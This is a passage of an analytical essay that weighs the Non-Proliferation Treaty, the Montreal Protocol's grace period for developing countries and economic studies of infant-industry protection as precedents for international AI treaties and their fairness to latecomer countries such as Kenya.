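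Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the best-known attempt to separate the two explanations in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, matched members with non-members that looked similar in the statistical model, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they estimated the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

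The study's weak point is that a statistical model can't match countries on intentions they hide, and governments that want a bomb take care to hide it. South Korea, for instance, had a secret weapons programme when it ratified the treaty in 1975 under American pressure, while Kenya had no such ambition. Both count as members, but the treaty could have restrained only South Korea. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge the problem, but calculate that the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Of 13 earlier quantitative studies they surveyed, six found that membership went with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can settle the question.

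American pressure may also deserve much of the credit. In *Stopping the Bomb*, Nicholas Miller, who also wrote the study of energy programmes, argues that the threat of American sanctions limited proliferation from the mid-1970s onwards. Reviewers in an ISSF roundtable found the argument convincing, and Fuhrmann noted that it implies there would otherwise be far more than nine nuclear powers. The effects of the treaty and the sanctions are hard to separate, because the treaty made a secret weapons programme a breach of law and required inspections that might find it, while the United States imposed much of the punishment.

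If Fuhrmann and Lupu are right that the treaty cut the pursuit of nuclear weapons by about five-sixths, it also preserved the five powers' lead over countries that would otherwise have built bombs. Its defenders therefore cannot easily credit it with preventing proliferation without conceding that it entrenched the hierarchy. But if members never wanted the bomb, the hierarchy would have existed without the treaty, which only gave it legal form, and critics would have to base their complaint on injustice alone.

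On balance, the evidence suggests that the treaty, backed by American pressure, held some countries back. It didn't create the gap between nuclear and non-nuclear states, since all five recognized nuclear powers had tested weapons before it opened for signature.

### Disarmament without a deadline

The non-nuclear states once had a way to pressure the five nuclear-weapon states. The treaty was due to run for 25 years, after which a majority of members would choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. With fixed periods, the non-nuclear states could have demanded progress on disarmament each time the treaty came up for renewal. Mexico tried something similar in 1990, when it insisted that any extension depend on progress towards a nuclear test ban.

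The United States, Britain and Russia wanted the treaty extended indefinitely, and American ambassadors lobbied for this in every member country. The State Department's office for the Pacific islands gave the islands' leaders plane tickets to New York, hotel bookings and instructions on how to vote. On 11 May 1995 the members approved the indefinite extension, along with decisions on disarmament and on reviewing the treaty, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The non-nuclear states had given up their best leverage in exchange for promises they could not enforce. The test ban treaty that followed has never entered into force, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist.

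The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mainly because the United States and Russia dismantled weapons after the Cold War. Critics of Article VI sometimes leave out this reduction. But none of the five nuclear-weapon states has given up its arsenal or set a date for doing so. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

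The review conference that members hold every five years ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The immediate dispute was over one sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on criticism of Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities.

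The collapse is therefore less useful to critics of nuclear inequality than it may seem, because it grew out of a war and a dispute over one country's compliance. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) identifies Iran as the primary cause, but suggests that something else might have made the conference fail anyway. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, likewise write that people were quick to blame the failure on the single paragraph.

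The drafting reveals more about the hierarchy. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear powers, despite their disagreements, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. It shrank from 13 pages to eight. According to the United Nations, the deleted lines included criticism of the modernisation and expansion of arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not allow the five to keep their weapons indefinitely.

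The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, had asserted that principle three weeks earlier. In its *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), the Movement complains of growing strain on the "grand bargain" behind the treaty. It asks for disarmament steps with deadlines, and for regular reports from each nuclear power on its number of warheads, its delivery vehicles and its stock of bomb material. Twelve states, including Chile, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines, also call progress "inadequate", above all on disarmament, in a working paper on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Japan relies on American nuclear protection, so the complaint isn't confined to countries outside the Western alliances.

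The majority won some points. American diplomats failed to delete support for the test ban treaty from the final draft, which would also have set aside time at the next conference, in 2031, to question the five nuclear-weapon states about their national reports. When the Iran dispute prevented the document's adoption, the United States proposed adopting the part on the review process separately, but Chatham House reports that Russia, China and Iran blocked the proposal.

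When a review conference fails, the treaty stays in force, which favors the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. They keep their weapons and a duty to negotiate disarmament that has no deadline, while non-nuclear states such as Kenya must still forgo the bomb and admit inspectors. Before 1995, the non-nuclear states could put pressure on the five because a vote on whether to continue the treaty was still ahead. An AI treaty that expired unless its members renewed it would keep that pressure on the countries leading in AI, at the risk that the safeguards would lapse if the talks failed.

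### How far the nuclear case carries over to AI

The NPT resembles a ban on new entrants, so it is a poorer guide to a compute ceiling, which would bind the leaders too. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the better precedent for denying supply. Its members wrote the rules without involving their customers, tightened them after a shock and later waived them for a favoured buyer.

Horowitz and Kahn think the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading, first because AI is a general-purpose technology. The most important geopolitical use of nuclear fission is the bomb, whereas the most common uses of AI are likely to be commercial, or military uses other than weapons. They conclude that rules for nuclear weapons are the wrong model for AI. The same difference also makes an unequal AI treaty harder to justify than the NPT. Germany, Japan and South Korea became rich without nuclear weapons, and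 the treaty, though it preserved a military hierarchy, did little to hold back their industries. A country without good AI might fall behind in medicine, manufacturing and scientific research as well as defence.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, a scarce ingredient that governments can withhold. Supporters of controls reply that advanced chips are such an ingredient. Hatz describes several proposals based on this comparison, including "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. The comparison is closer than Horowitz and Kahn allow. Uranium ore is fairly common, but few countries know how to build a plant that enriches it. Advanced chips are likewise made mostly of silicon, but they come from a handful of factories that are extremely difficult to build.

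Horowitz and Kahn answer that smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, that Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own, and that better algorithms get more out of the chips a country already has. Their most persuasive point is that a trained model is software, which people can copy as often as they like, whereas the plutonium in one bomb can't also be used in another. Controlling chips therefore can't keep a published model from spreading.

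They expect export controls to give the leading country a period of advantage before its competitors catch up. If they are right, AI restrictions would entrench a lead for less time than the NPT did, and critics who cite the treaty as proof that the divide would be permanent are overstating their case. But the countries most likely to catch up are large ones with industries of their own. China could build its own chip factories, much as the Soviet Union and later India built bombs despite outside opposition, while Kenya has no such prospect. Controls might then fail to hold back the rival they target while still restricting countries that nobody was worried about.

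Horowitz and Kahn's last objection is that the value of AI rises gradually with its quality, whereas even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. A Kenyan hospital with a model two years behind the best would still have most of what it needs, although a Kenyan software company competing with American ones might not. A limit that left older models available would therefore do less damage than a ban on nuclear weapons does to a government that wants them. Horowitz and Kahn accept one possible exception, a superintelligent system that gave its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept unproven. But the strictest AI treaties aim to prevent that very system, and if it did confer such an advantage, a treaty that let only a few countries build it would divide the world more deeply than the NPT has.

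## The record of the Montreal Protocol's grace period

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, with rich countries acting first. The ozone layer is the part of the upper atmosphere that filters out harmful ultraviolet light. The main chemicals destroying it were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and foam. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) puts the American share of world CFC production and consumption at about a third. India and China used very little per person but expected to use far more as their people bought refrigerators.

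### Who could wait, and for how long

Article 5 of the treaty gives some developing countries later deadlines, so diplomats call them Article 5 countries. Under the current text, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country qualified if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and related chemicals per person a year. It could then delay its CFC obligations for ten years to meet its "basic domestic needs". In the meantime, its consumption could grow to no more than 0.3 kilograms per person.

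When the delay ended, the country had to freeze its consumption and then cut it in steps. The cuts started from its average consumption for 1995 to 1997, or from 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower.

| Obligation | Rich countries | Article 5 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze CFCs | 1989 | 1999 |
| Stop using CFCs | 1996 | 2010 |
| Freeze HCFCs | 1996 | 2013 |
| Stop using HCFCs, except for small allowances | 2020 | 2030 |

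In 1990 governments set 2000 as the final deadline for CFCs in rich countries, which made it 2010 for Article 5 countries. The rich countries later brought their own deadline forward to 1996 while the others kept 2010, so the gap grew to 14 years.

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) came into wide use as substitutes for CFCs. They damage the ozone layer much less, but enough that governments decided to phase them out too. Article 5 countries had to cut their HCFC consumption by 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020 and 67.5% by 2025. They must stop in 2030, apart from a small allowance until 2040, mainly for servicing old equipment.

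### Why India and China held out

Only 24 countries, most of them developed, signed the treaty in 1987, according to GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*. India and China stayed out, although the treaty already offered the ten-year delay.

They objected to the terms on money and technology. In the 1987 wording of Article 5, published by the Ozone Secretariat, governments promised only to "facilitate" access to substitutes and the provision of aid, credits and subsidies, and named no sum. The Stimson Center writes that India worried about depending on developed countries for technology, while those countries worried about protecting intellectual property. According to The Hindu, India wanted a fund of $1 billion and tried to make technology transfer mandatory.

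Indian companies also had recent investments to protect. They had bought their CFC technology only in the late 1980s, for $1.5 million, and were still recovering the cost, according to a case study in *Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a collection edited by Jha and Hoffmann for the UN's trade and development body.

The two countries could hold out for concessions because the treaty would probably have failed without them. They had about two billion people between them, and if their annual use had risen to 0.3 kilograms per person, they would have used about 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the world used in the mid-1980s. At the same rate, Kenya would have used about 7,000 tonnes, so it could not have won concessions by threatening not to join.

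Governments answered many of the objections when they amended the treaty in London in June 1990. The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries contribute to it, and Article 5 countries can draw on it to cover "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of switching to safer chemicals. If a refrigerator factory needs new machines, and the ordinary version costs $1 million but the ozone-safe version costs $1.4 million, the Fund could pay the $400,000 difference. Governments also promised to transfer the best available substitutes on fair and most favourable terms.

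The amendment tied the poorer countries' duties to these promises of money and technology. Article 5 now states that their capacity to comply "will depend upon" this help. A country that cannot comply because the help has not arrived may notify the treaty's secretariat, and nobody may use the non-compliance procedure against it until the members have met to consider its case. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also promised technology, but it gave non-nuclear states no comparable defence if the technology did not arrive.

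Article 5 countries also got an equal say over the Fund's money. They hold seven of the 14 seats on its executive committee, and the treaty's other members hold the rest. A decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so the donors can't impose a spending rule on the recipients. The members for 2026 include Cameroon, Cuba and Lesotho alongside Japan and the United States, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/19* and the committee's later records. In Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty, by contrast, only the United States and China would start with a veto.

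China joined the amended treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The Fund began with $240 million for its first three years, including $80 million for those two countries. This was far less than India had asked for.

### What the Fund has paid and who has complied

Donors have pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund since 1991, and the Fund has approved $4.49 billion of spending, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The money has gone to 10,584 projects in 144 countries. Approved spending averages about $130 million a year, or less than $1 million a year per country.

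Donors have recently become less generous. In November 2026 governments agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new money, the Ozone Secretariat reports. The rest is left over from earlier years. Earlier in the year, the Secretariat told governments that the treaty's technical and economic experts had estimated the need at between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion. Their report, TEAP (2026), lists every replenishment since 1994, and none brought in less than $400 million of new contributions.

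The large amount left over suggests that a shortage of pledges was not the only problem. The non-profit Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) criticises the Fund for leaving so much of its budget unspent.

Compliance has nevertheless been very good. The Fund reports that Article 5 countries have phased out CFCs and four other groups of ozone-destroying chemicals. Their latest reported HCFC consumption was 35.9% of the baseline, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). The limit was 65% until the end of 2024 and then fell to 32.5%. The Fund's staff expect the complete 2025 figures to show that the group as a whole met the new limit.

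There have been serious breaches. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of CFC-11, which had been illegal everywhere since 2010, and the Environmental Investigation Agency traced them to factories in China. China then took action against the violators. Such a breach may not appear in the official figures, because governments report their own consumption.

The committee that examines breaches has ten members from different regions. Linda Kosgei of Kenya chaired its July 2026 meeting, where Israel's representative explained why her country had exceeded its HCFC limit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives Kenyan officials no similar way to hold American or Chinese officials to account.

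### The dispute over HFC-134a

A country can comply with the treaty by importing substitutes from the companies that invented them, but India's CFC producers wanted to make the substitutes themselves. Jayashree Watal, who had negotiated for India on intellectual property, examined their attempts in a case study for Jha and Hoffmann's collection, drawing on interviews with companies and industry associations.

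The producers were most interested in HFC-134a, a gas that does not harm ozone and that refrigerator and car makers were adopting in place of CFCs. One Indian company asked a multinational for the technology, and the multinational quoted $25 million. It also suggested a joint venture with itself as majority owner, or a sale that restricted exports from India. The Indian company rejected all three offers.

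Indian producers calculated that the technology was worth at most $8 million to them, assuming the gas sold for $4.50 a kilogram. By 1997 the price had fallen to $3 or less, and industry sources cut the estimate to $2 million. They feared further price cuts once the established producers had recovered their fixed costs. Falling prices over time helped anyone who had to buy the gas, including refrigerator makers in countries like Kenya, but made a new Indian factory harder to justify.

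These figures come largely from the buyers, who had an incentive to call the price excessive. The quote was high but within the $10 million to $25 million that a study for the World Bank had estimated for the technology fee. The Multilateral Fund told Watal it knew of no difficulties in obtaining refrigeration technology in India. But cost alone doesn't easily explain the demand for export restrictions. The industry's explanation was that the owners of the technology did not want India as a competitor.

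Patents strengthened the owners' position. Every producer of HFC-134a held at least one worldwide patent on making or purifying it, and most of these patents would outlast the 2010 deadline for Article 5 countries. According to Watal's industry sources, Chinese and Russian scientists had also worked out how to make HFC-227ea, a fire-extinguishing gas, but an American company's patent would stop them from selling the final product.

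India switched easily where the substitute was not patented. Makers of insecticide sprays began replacing CFCs before India joined the treaty, because the alternative propellant cost less than half as much and a state-owned company could supply it. Foam makers also found cheap, unpatented substitutes.

The Fund helped the producers less than India had hoped. Its donors would pay for Indian research on HFC-134a only if India promised never to ask for money to buy technology in the same sector. India thought this was too much to give up, and two producers commissioned the research from an Indian institute at their own expense. Down To Earth's *The gas game* reports that the Fund would not pay for patents and royalties either, although governments had listed both among the costs it could cover. Many developing countries turned instead to HCFCs, which were cheaper, and later had to phase those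 out too.

The Fund's limits on how much it would pay per tonne of chemical also held back technology transfer, according to Down To Earth's *Operationalising technology transfer*. In Watal's example, a large Indian firm could have bought the technology for a fire-extinguishing powder for $1 million, but the Fund's rules would have provided only about $450,000.

Business Line's *India to seek review of tech transfer rules* (1999) reported that India and other developing countries were still trying to renegotiate the terms seven years after India joined the Protocol.

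### Who makes and owns refrigerants now

One country, China, has largely closed the gap in production. By the time of the 2016 negotiations on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the family of gases that includes HFC-134a, China made 60% of the world's supply, according to Down To Earth's *A win-win deal*. India made less than 3%, though the Indian company SRF eventually made HFC-134a with technology it developed itself. Most other Article 5 countries, including Kenya, make no refrigerants and import what they need.

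China's enormous manufacturing industry and domestic market are more likely explanations for its success than the grace period. China and India had similar deadlines and access to the same Fund, so neither the deadlines nor the Fund can explain why China now makes at least twenty times as much as India. South Korea had also shown that a latecomer could master this kind of chemistry without the treaty's help. A state research institute there developed CFC technology, and production began in 1977, ten years before governments signed the Protocol.

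Ownership has changed less than production. The American companies Honeywell and DuPont developed the gas that replaced HFC-134a in most new cars, and Honeywell and DuPont's spinoff Chemours came to control the main patents. Navin Fluorine, an Indian company that used to make CFCs, now employs workers at a factory in India to make one of Honeywell's newer gases under contract, but Honeywell owns the product.

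An opinion piece published by IDSA (2013), a defence research institute in Delhi, argued that each new generation of gases benefits the multinationals that hold the patents. *Cooling India with Less Warming* (2014), published by IGSD, an American environmental institute that campaigns for faster phase-outs, replies that patents have not historically stopped developing countries from expanding production. It argues that the grace period helps, because patents have often expired by the time developing countries have to switch. IGSD also notes that the Japanese company Daikin offered free licences for its patents on HFC-32, which is now one of the most widely used HFCs in Article 5 countries.

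IGSD's argument is sound when a delay outlasts the patents, which usually last 20 years. It fits HFC-134a poorly, since Watal expected most of the patents on it to run past 2010. A company can also patent improvements to a product, or move on to a new one, while latecomers wait for the first patent to expire.

### How much the delay achieved by itself

The effect of the delay is hard to isolate because most developing countries received it together with money and the threat of trade restrictions. The treaty bars members from trading CFCs with non-members and also restricts trade in products that contain CFCs. Jha and Hoffmann's collection describes the different ways Thailand, South Korea and India came to join, which give some idea of what the delay, the money and the threat each contributed.

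Thailand joined in 1989, before the Fund existed. It made no CFCs and would have lost its main suppliers by staying out. It also wanted to protect its electronics exports. After 1993 its imports of ozone-destroying solvents for electronics fell by almost 95%, because alternatives cost little more and the foreign companies that owned many of the factories already had the technology. Much of the grace period was unnecessary there, since Thailand was likely to finish its phase-out well before the deadline.

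South Korea joined in 1992 without a grace period and had to contribute to the Fund, because its consumption of 0.62 kilograms per person was above the limit. More than 40% of its electronics exports were subject to the treaty's controls, so it had a lot to lose by staying out. It cut its consumption below the limit within a year and gained the grace period in 1994, but agreed not to seek money from the Fund. Trade pressure could evidently persuade a country to join without a promise of extra time or money. The pressure had limits, though, since South Korea waited five years to join.

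The grace period alone had not persuaded India to join the treaty in 1987. It joined later mainly because it expected money and technology. Trade had some influence, since Indian producers wanted to export CFCs to member countries, but India made enough for its own needs and could have managed outside the treaty for some time.

North Korea is the closest case to a test of delay without money. It had the same late deadlines as other Article 5 countries, but UN sanctions ended the programmes that were helping it to phase out HCFCs. It exceeded its agreed limits in 2021, 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 the treaty's members suspended HCFC trade with it, the first time they had imposed such a penalty. North Korea replied that its plan had depended on assistance that never came, an argument much like the one Article 5 allows. The case is only suggestive, because North Korea is unusually isolated and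 did stay within its limits in 2020 and 2022.

The delay was most useful where substitutes were expensive. In India in the 1990s, for example, CFC-free asthma inhalers cost 10 to 15 times as much as the local CFC version, and the patent was due to last beyond 2010. The delay gave poor patients several more years of affordable treatment. It also let refrigerator makers keep using their existing machinery for longer. In South Korea, one large company spent more than $130 million on a plant for CFC-free refrigerators.

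This evidence suggests that the phase-out was possible mainly because substitutes were cheap, and that reluctant countries joined mainly because of money and trade restrictions. The grace period made compliance cheaper and the treaty easier to defend as fair. But it did little to help latecomers acquire the leading companies' technology, and it may have left Indian producers further behind on HFC-134a.

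### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Aparajita Banerjee, a researcher at a German development institute, warns that a proposed fossil-fuel treaty could not copy everything that made the Montreal Protocol succeed (Banerjee 2025, in *Montreal Protocol*). An AI treaty would have at least as much trouble doing so.

People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which gas was in the pipes, so they lost little from a ban on CFCs once a safe gas was available. AI restrictions, by contrast, usually limit the capability that users want. If a Kenyan company wants a model that can design drugs as well as the best American one, a limit on training large models may prevent it from having one. The ozone comparison works better for uses such as translation, where a smaller model may be good enough.

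Banning the old product also created a market for the leading chemical companies' new one. Down To Earth notes that firms such as DuPont and the British company ICI were well placed to sell the alternatives. A compute ceiling, by contrast, would stop today's AI leaders from training their next and most valuable product. They might still profit from selling existing models without new competition, but that would strengthen the complaint that the rules protect them.

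A fund for AI would also need a different purpose. The Multilateral Fund pays countries the extra cost of giving up a technology, which engineers can estimate factory by factory. Countries that accept limits on AI would want help acquiring the technology, or compensation for income they might have earned from it. Nobody can calculate that income with much confidence, and it could be far more than the $130 million a year that has been enough for ozone.

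Both groups of countries also end at the same level under the ozone treaty. Everyone stops using CFCs, and heavy use in the 1970s gives a country no special right to them now. Even for HFCs, which governments are reducing but not eliminating, the final cuts are 80% for most Article 5 countries and 85% for everyone else, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). An AI treaty with one final ceiling for all countries would match this only if the leaders also retired or shared their older, larger models.

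The most serious difference is that a latecomer's AI project may be as dangerous as an early one, while the cap of 0.3 kilograms per person limited the harm from late users of CFCs. The permitted CFCs were also spread across millions of refrigerators and spray cans. A per-person allowance of computation for AI would be much riskier, because a government could pool the whole national allowance in a single training run.

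## Economic studies of latecomers, protection and denied technology

India's chemical companies wanted to make the new refrigerants themselves, and economists have argued since the nineteenth century about what latecomers like them need. Friedrich List wrote in *The National System of Political Economy* (1841) that Britain had built up its industries behind tariffs and shipping laws, then urged free trade on everyone else, like a man who climbs a ladder and kicks it away. He wanted German states to tax imported manufactures until their own factories could compete. Economists call this infant-industry protection, which temporarily shields a new domestic industry from foreign competition while its firms learn.

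List recommended protection only for some countries. He thought that small states could not support a full range of industries, and that tropical countries, which would include Kenya, should grow crops and trade them for manufactures.

Chang (2002), in *Kicking Away the Ladder*, extended List's complaint to almost all of today's rich countries. He writes that Britain protected its industries heavily from 1721 until about 1860, and that the United States was the most protected economy in the world between its Civil War and the Second World War. Some countries also copied freely. Switzerland had no patent law until 1907, and the Netherlands had none from 1869 to 1912.

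Chang also claims that these policies helped make rich countries rich, and that poor countries suffer when they cannot use them. Income per head in developing countries grew by 3% a year between 1960 and 1980, but by only 1.5% over the next two decades, when rich countries were pressing them to open their markets. He accuses rich countries of hypocrisy because the loan conditions and trade rules they set forbid what they once did themselves.

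The charge of entrenchment depends on the claim that protection helped the countries that used it, because if tariffs did nothing for the United States, a rule against them does Kenya no harm. The accusation of hypocrisy could be fair even if tariffs never helped anyone.

### Irwin's objection and Chang's reply

The trade historian Douglas Irwin disputed the causal claim in a review of Chang's book (Irwin (2004), in *Kicking Away the Ladder*). The nineteenth-century United States had high tariffs, but it also had widespread literacy and land ownership, stable government and a huge internal market without trade barriers. Irwin thinks it would have grown even with very inefficient trade policies. He cites Stephen Broadberry's finding that the country overtook Britain largely by raising productivity in services, which tariffs on goods did not protect.

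Irwin also objects that Chang looked only at countries that succeeded. If the countries that stayed poor had even higher tariffs, the pattern would mean something different. He also denies that anyone has removed the ladder, because Article XVIII of the world's main trade agreement lets governments protect selected industries to promote development.

Chang has replied that the countries that failed had mostly followed free-market policies. In The Independent, he called it a myth that developing countries had tried protection and failed miserably. The economist William Easterly said that rich countries had protected farming more often than industry. Chang responded in a letter to The New York Review of Books, citing a study by Sibylle Lehmann and Kevin O'Rourke. Lehmann and O'Rourke found that among fairly developed countries between 1875 and 1913, high industrial tariffs went with faster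 growth, while high agricultural tariffs generally did not.

This supports Chang's factual claims but is still a correlation. His comparison of growth before and after 1980 has the same weakness, because Latin America and Africa faced a debt crisis in the 1980s as well as pressure to liberalise. Irwin's list of American advantages shows only that tariffs may have been unnecessary. Neither man could settle the question by comparing whole countries, which differ in too many ways.

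The trade rules that Chang criticises contain grace periods. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on patents, India had until 2005 to start granting patents on medicines themselves, not just on the processes for making them. Its drug companies were already large and used the time well. The poorest countries have until 2034, but few have a drug industry that could use the extra time. Bangladesh is the main exception.

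### How temporary shelter could have a lasting effect

Suppose imported yarn costs 10 francs and a new French mill can make it for 15. The mill's cost would fall by one franc with each year of experience, but nobody buys its yarn at 15, so it closes. If something keeps imports out for five years, the mill gets its cost down to 10 and can survive when they return. During those years, French customers pay extra for yarn, from 5 francs in the first year down to 1 franc in the last.

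The example assumes that the foreign mills' costs stay the same. If they also fall by one franc a year, the French mill stays 5 francs behind. If they fall by half a franc a year, closing the gap takes ten years. Protection therefore works only when the latecomer learns faster than the leader, and whether it does is an empirical question.

Réka Juhász found an unusually good way to test this. In 1806 Napoleon closed the ports he controlled to British goods, hoping to damage Britain's economy. He had no particular wish to help the French cotton industry, and once said it would be better to ban cotton from the Continent for ever. British traders could still smuggle yarn through Spain and the Mediterranean, so southern France was not much harder to reach than before. But northern France, which had been close to London by sea, became much harder to reach.

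In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2018) compared how cotton spinning changed in regions that the blockade sheltered more and regions it sheltered less. Her 2015 working version describes the method in detail. She used a shipping newspaper to reconstruct trade routes, then calculated the cheapest route from London to each French department, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. On this measure, the average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. She had figures for 88 departments in both 1803 and 1812, and over those years the French Empire's stock of mechanical spindles grew from about 380,000 to 1.4 million.

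Most of the growth was in the north. A department three-quarters of the way up the ranking by added distance gained more spindles per person than one a quarter of the way up, and the difference was about as large as the average department's spindles per person in 1812. Juhász found no such pattern in wool spinning or leather, industries that traded less with Britain and whose technology had not changed. This makes it less likely that some other effect of the war favoured the north.

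The advantage outlasted the blockade. Each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade's protection was associated with two or three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. Firms in the more protected departments were also more productive in 1840. Industrial output per person was still higher there in 1860, but by 1896 the difference was no longer detectable. France kept tariffs on British cotton after the war, so the regional comparison doesn't prove that French mills could have survived free trade. Still, France went from being a net importer of cotton goods to a net exporter, and cotton made up 7.5% of its exports by 1828.

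This is good evidence, from one industry, for the mechanism that List and Chang describe. But northern France already had important advantages before the blockade. The machines were cheap, with an early spinning jenny costing about seven weeks of a spinner's wages. French spies and manufacturers had obtained British designs, and before the Revolution the state had paid at least 100 foreign workers to build machines. Juhász warns that protection can be an "extremely blunt tool" where such conditions are missing. She also told the American Economic Association that companies now move technology and people around the world much more easily, so countries may catch up faster without protection (Smith (2018), in *Testing the infant-industry argument*).

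The blockade also took the competitor's product off the market, which a grace period does not do. If an AI treaty gave Kenya ten extra years before a compute ceiling applied, American and Chinese models would still be on sale in Nairobi during those years. A Kenyan developer would have permission to train a larger model but no customers sheltered from foreign competition to pay for it. The ceiling might help the developer a little by slowing the leaders' learning, but the delay itself would not help.

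### South Korea's six-year drive

In January 1973 South Korea's military ruler, Park Chung-hee, began a drive to build six industries: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. President Nixon had announced that America's Asian allies would have to do more to defend themselves, and South Korea could not make its own arms. Foreign lenders were sceptical. In 1969 the World Bank had helped block an earlier steel project, concluding that the country had no comparative advantage in steel and could do better by making something else.

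In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Lane (2025) compared the targeted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. Before 1973, the government had given much the same help to any company that exported. Afterwards, it steered credit towards the targeted industries through policy loans, with interest rates averaging five percentage points below ordinary ones. It also gave them tax breaks and let them import equipment duty-free. Tariffs on competing foreign products did not rise much, so this policy differed from the one List advocated.

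Relative to 1972, output grew over 100% more in the targeted industries than in the others, and output per worker grew over 15% more. Park was assassinated in 1979 and his successors dismantled the programme, but the targeted industries kept their lead. Some export gains came only in the 1980s, so an assessment in 1979 would have missed them. Industries that bought Korean steel or chemicals also did better.

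The planners studied Japan's earlier programme and picked industries that seemed within reach, so these industries might have grown quickly anyway. Lane checks for this by looking at trends before 1973 and comparing Korean industries with the same industries abroad, and the main result holds. He does not count the drive's costs, so he cannot say whether it left South Korea as a whole better off. He adds that success probably depended on a capable bureaucracy and on political incentives that many governments lack.

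The untargeted industries are the most telling comparison for a rule that only adds time. They had the same six years and the same government but grew much less. The targeted industries also received cheap capital, and South Korea could buy technology it lacked. Japanese steelmakers supplied the technology for its first large steel mill, at Pohang, and Japanese reparations paid for much of it. A government with the same six years but neither the loans nor a willing supplier would probably have achieved much less.

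### Technology that arrives early and stays scarce

Both cases concern countries that were already fairly close to the leaders. The broadest evidence on countries further behind comes from *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017). The paper tracks 25 technologies across 139 countries over 200 years, and measures how late each technology reached a country separately from how much the country went on to use it.

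They did this by studying the shape of growth curves. A country adds telephones quickly when it first starts using them and more slowly later, so the bend in the curve indicates when it started. If two countries' curves bend at the same time but one stays lower, the country with the lower curve uses the technology less. Comin and Mestieri adjust for income, so their measure of use captures more than poor countries buying less of everything.

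| Technology | Year invented | Average delay in adoption | Average use, as a share of the Western level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Delays in adopting new technologies have shrunk greatly, most of all in poor countries. But the gap between rich and poor countries in how much they use those technologies has widened, and is larger for recent technologies than for those of 200 years ago. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a model of growth, the spread of technology accounted for about three-quarters of that increase. Much of the divergence came from late adoption in the nineteenth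 century and from low use in the twentieth.

These are estimates from a model, and about a third of the country-technology pairs gave results too implausible or imprecise to use. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use diverged. Bad roads, expensive credit and companies that lobby against new competitors could all contribute, and so could patents and export restrictions.

Even so, the finding weakens the claim that a treaty would create the divide in AI. Large gaps opened up in the use of cars, electricity and the internet, although no treaty reserved them for a few countries. The finding also weakens the case for grace periods, which delay a country's treaty obligations. A delay remedies the late arrival of a technology, but AI has not arrived late. Kenyans could use ChatGPT within months of its release. They lack the means to use AI as heavily as Americans do, and a later deadline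 does not provide those means.

### India's supercomputers

Supporters of self-reliance often answer that a country can benefit greatly from being refused a technology. Their favourite example is the Indian supercomputer. In the mid-1980s India asked to buy a Cray, then the leading American make, to forecast the monsoon. The US government feared that Indian scientists would use it to design nuclear weapons or missiles, and refused to sell the model India wanted.

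In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in Pune, under the engineer Vijay Bhatkar, and gave it three years and 300 million rupees (about $20 million) to build a substitute. The machine, PARAM 8000, was ready in 1991. It linked 64 ordinary processors that worked on different parts of a problem at once, instead of using a few very fast ones. In theory it could perform about a billion operations a second, though it was much slower on real problems. India exported a few of the machines.

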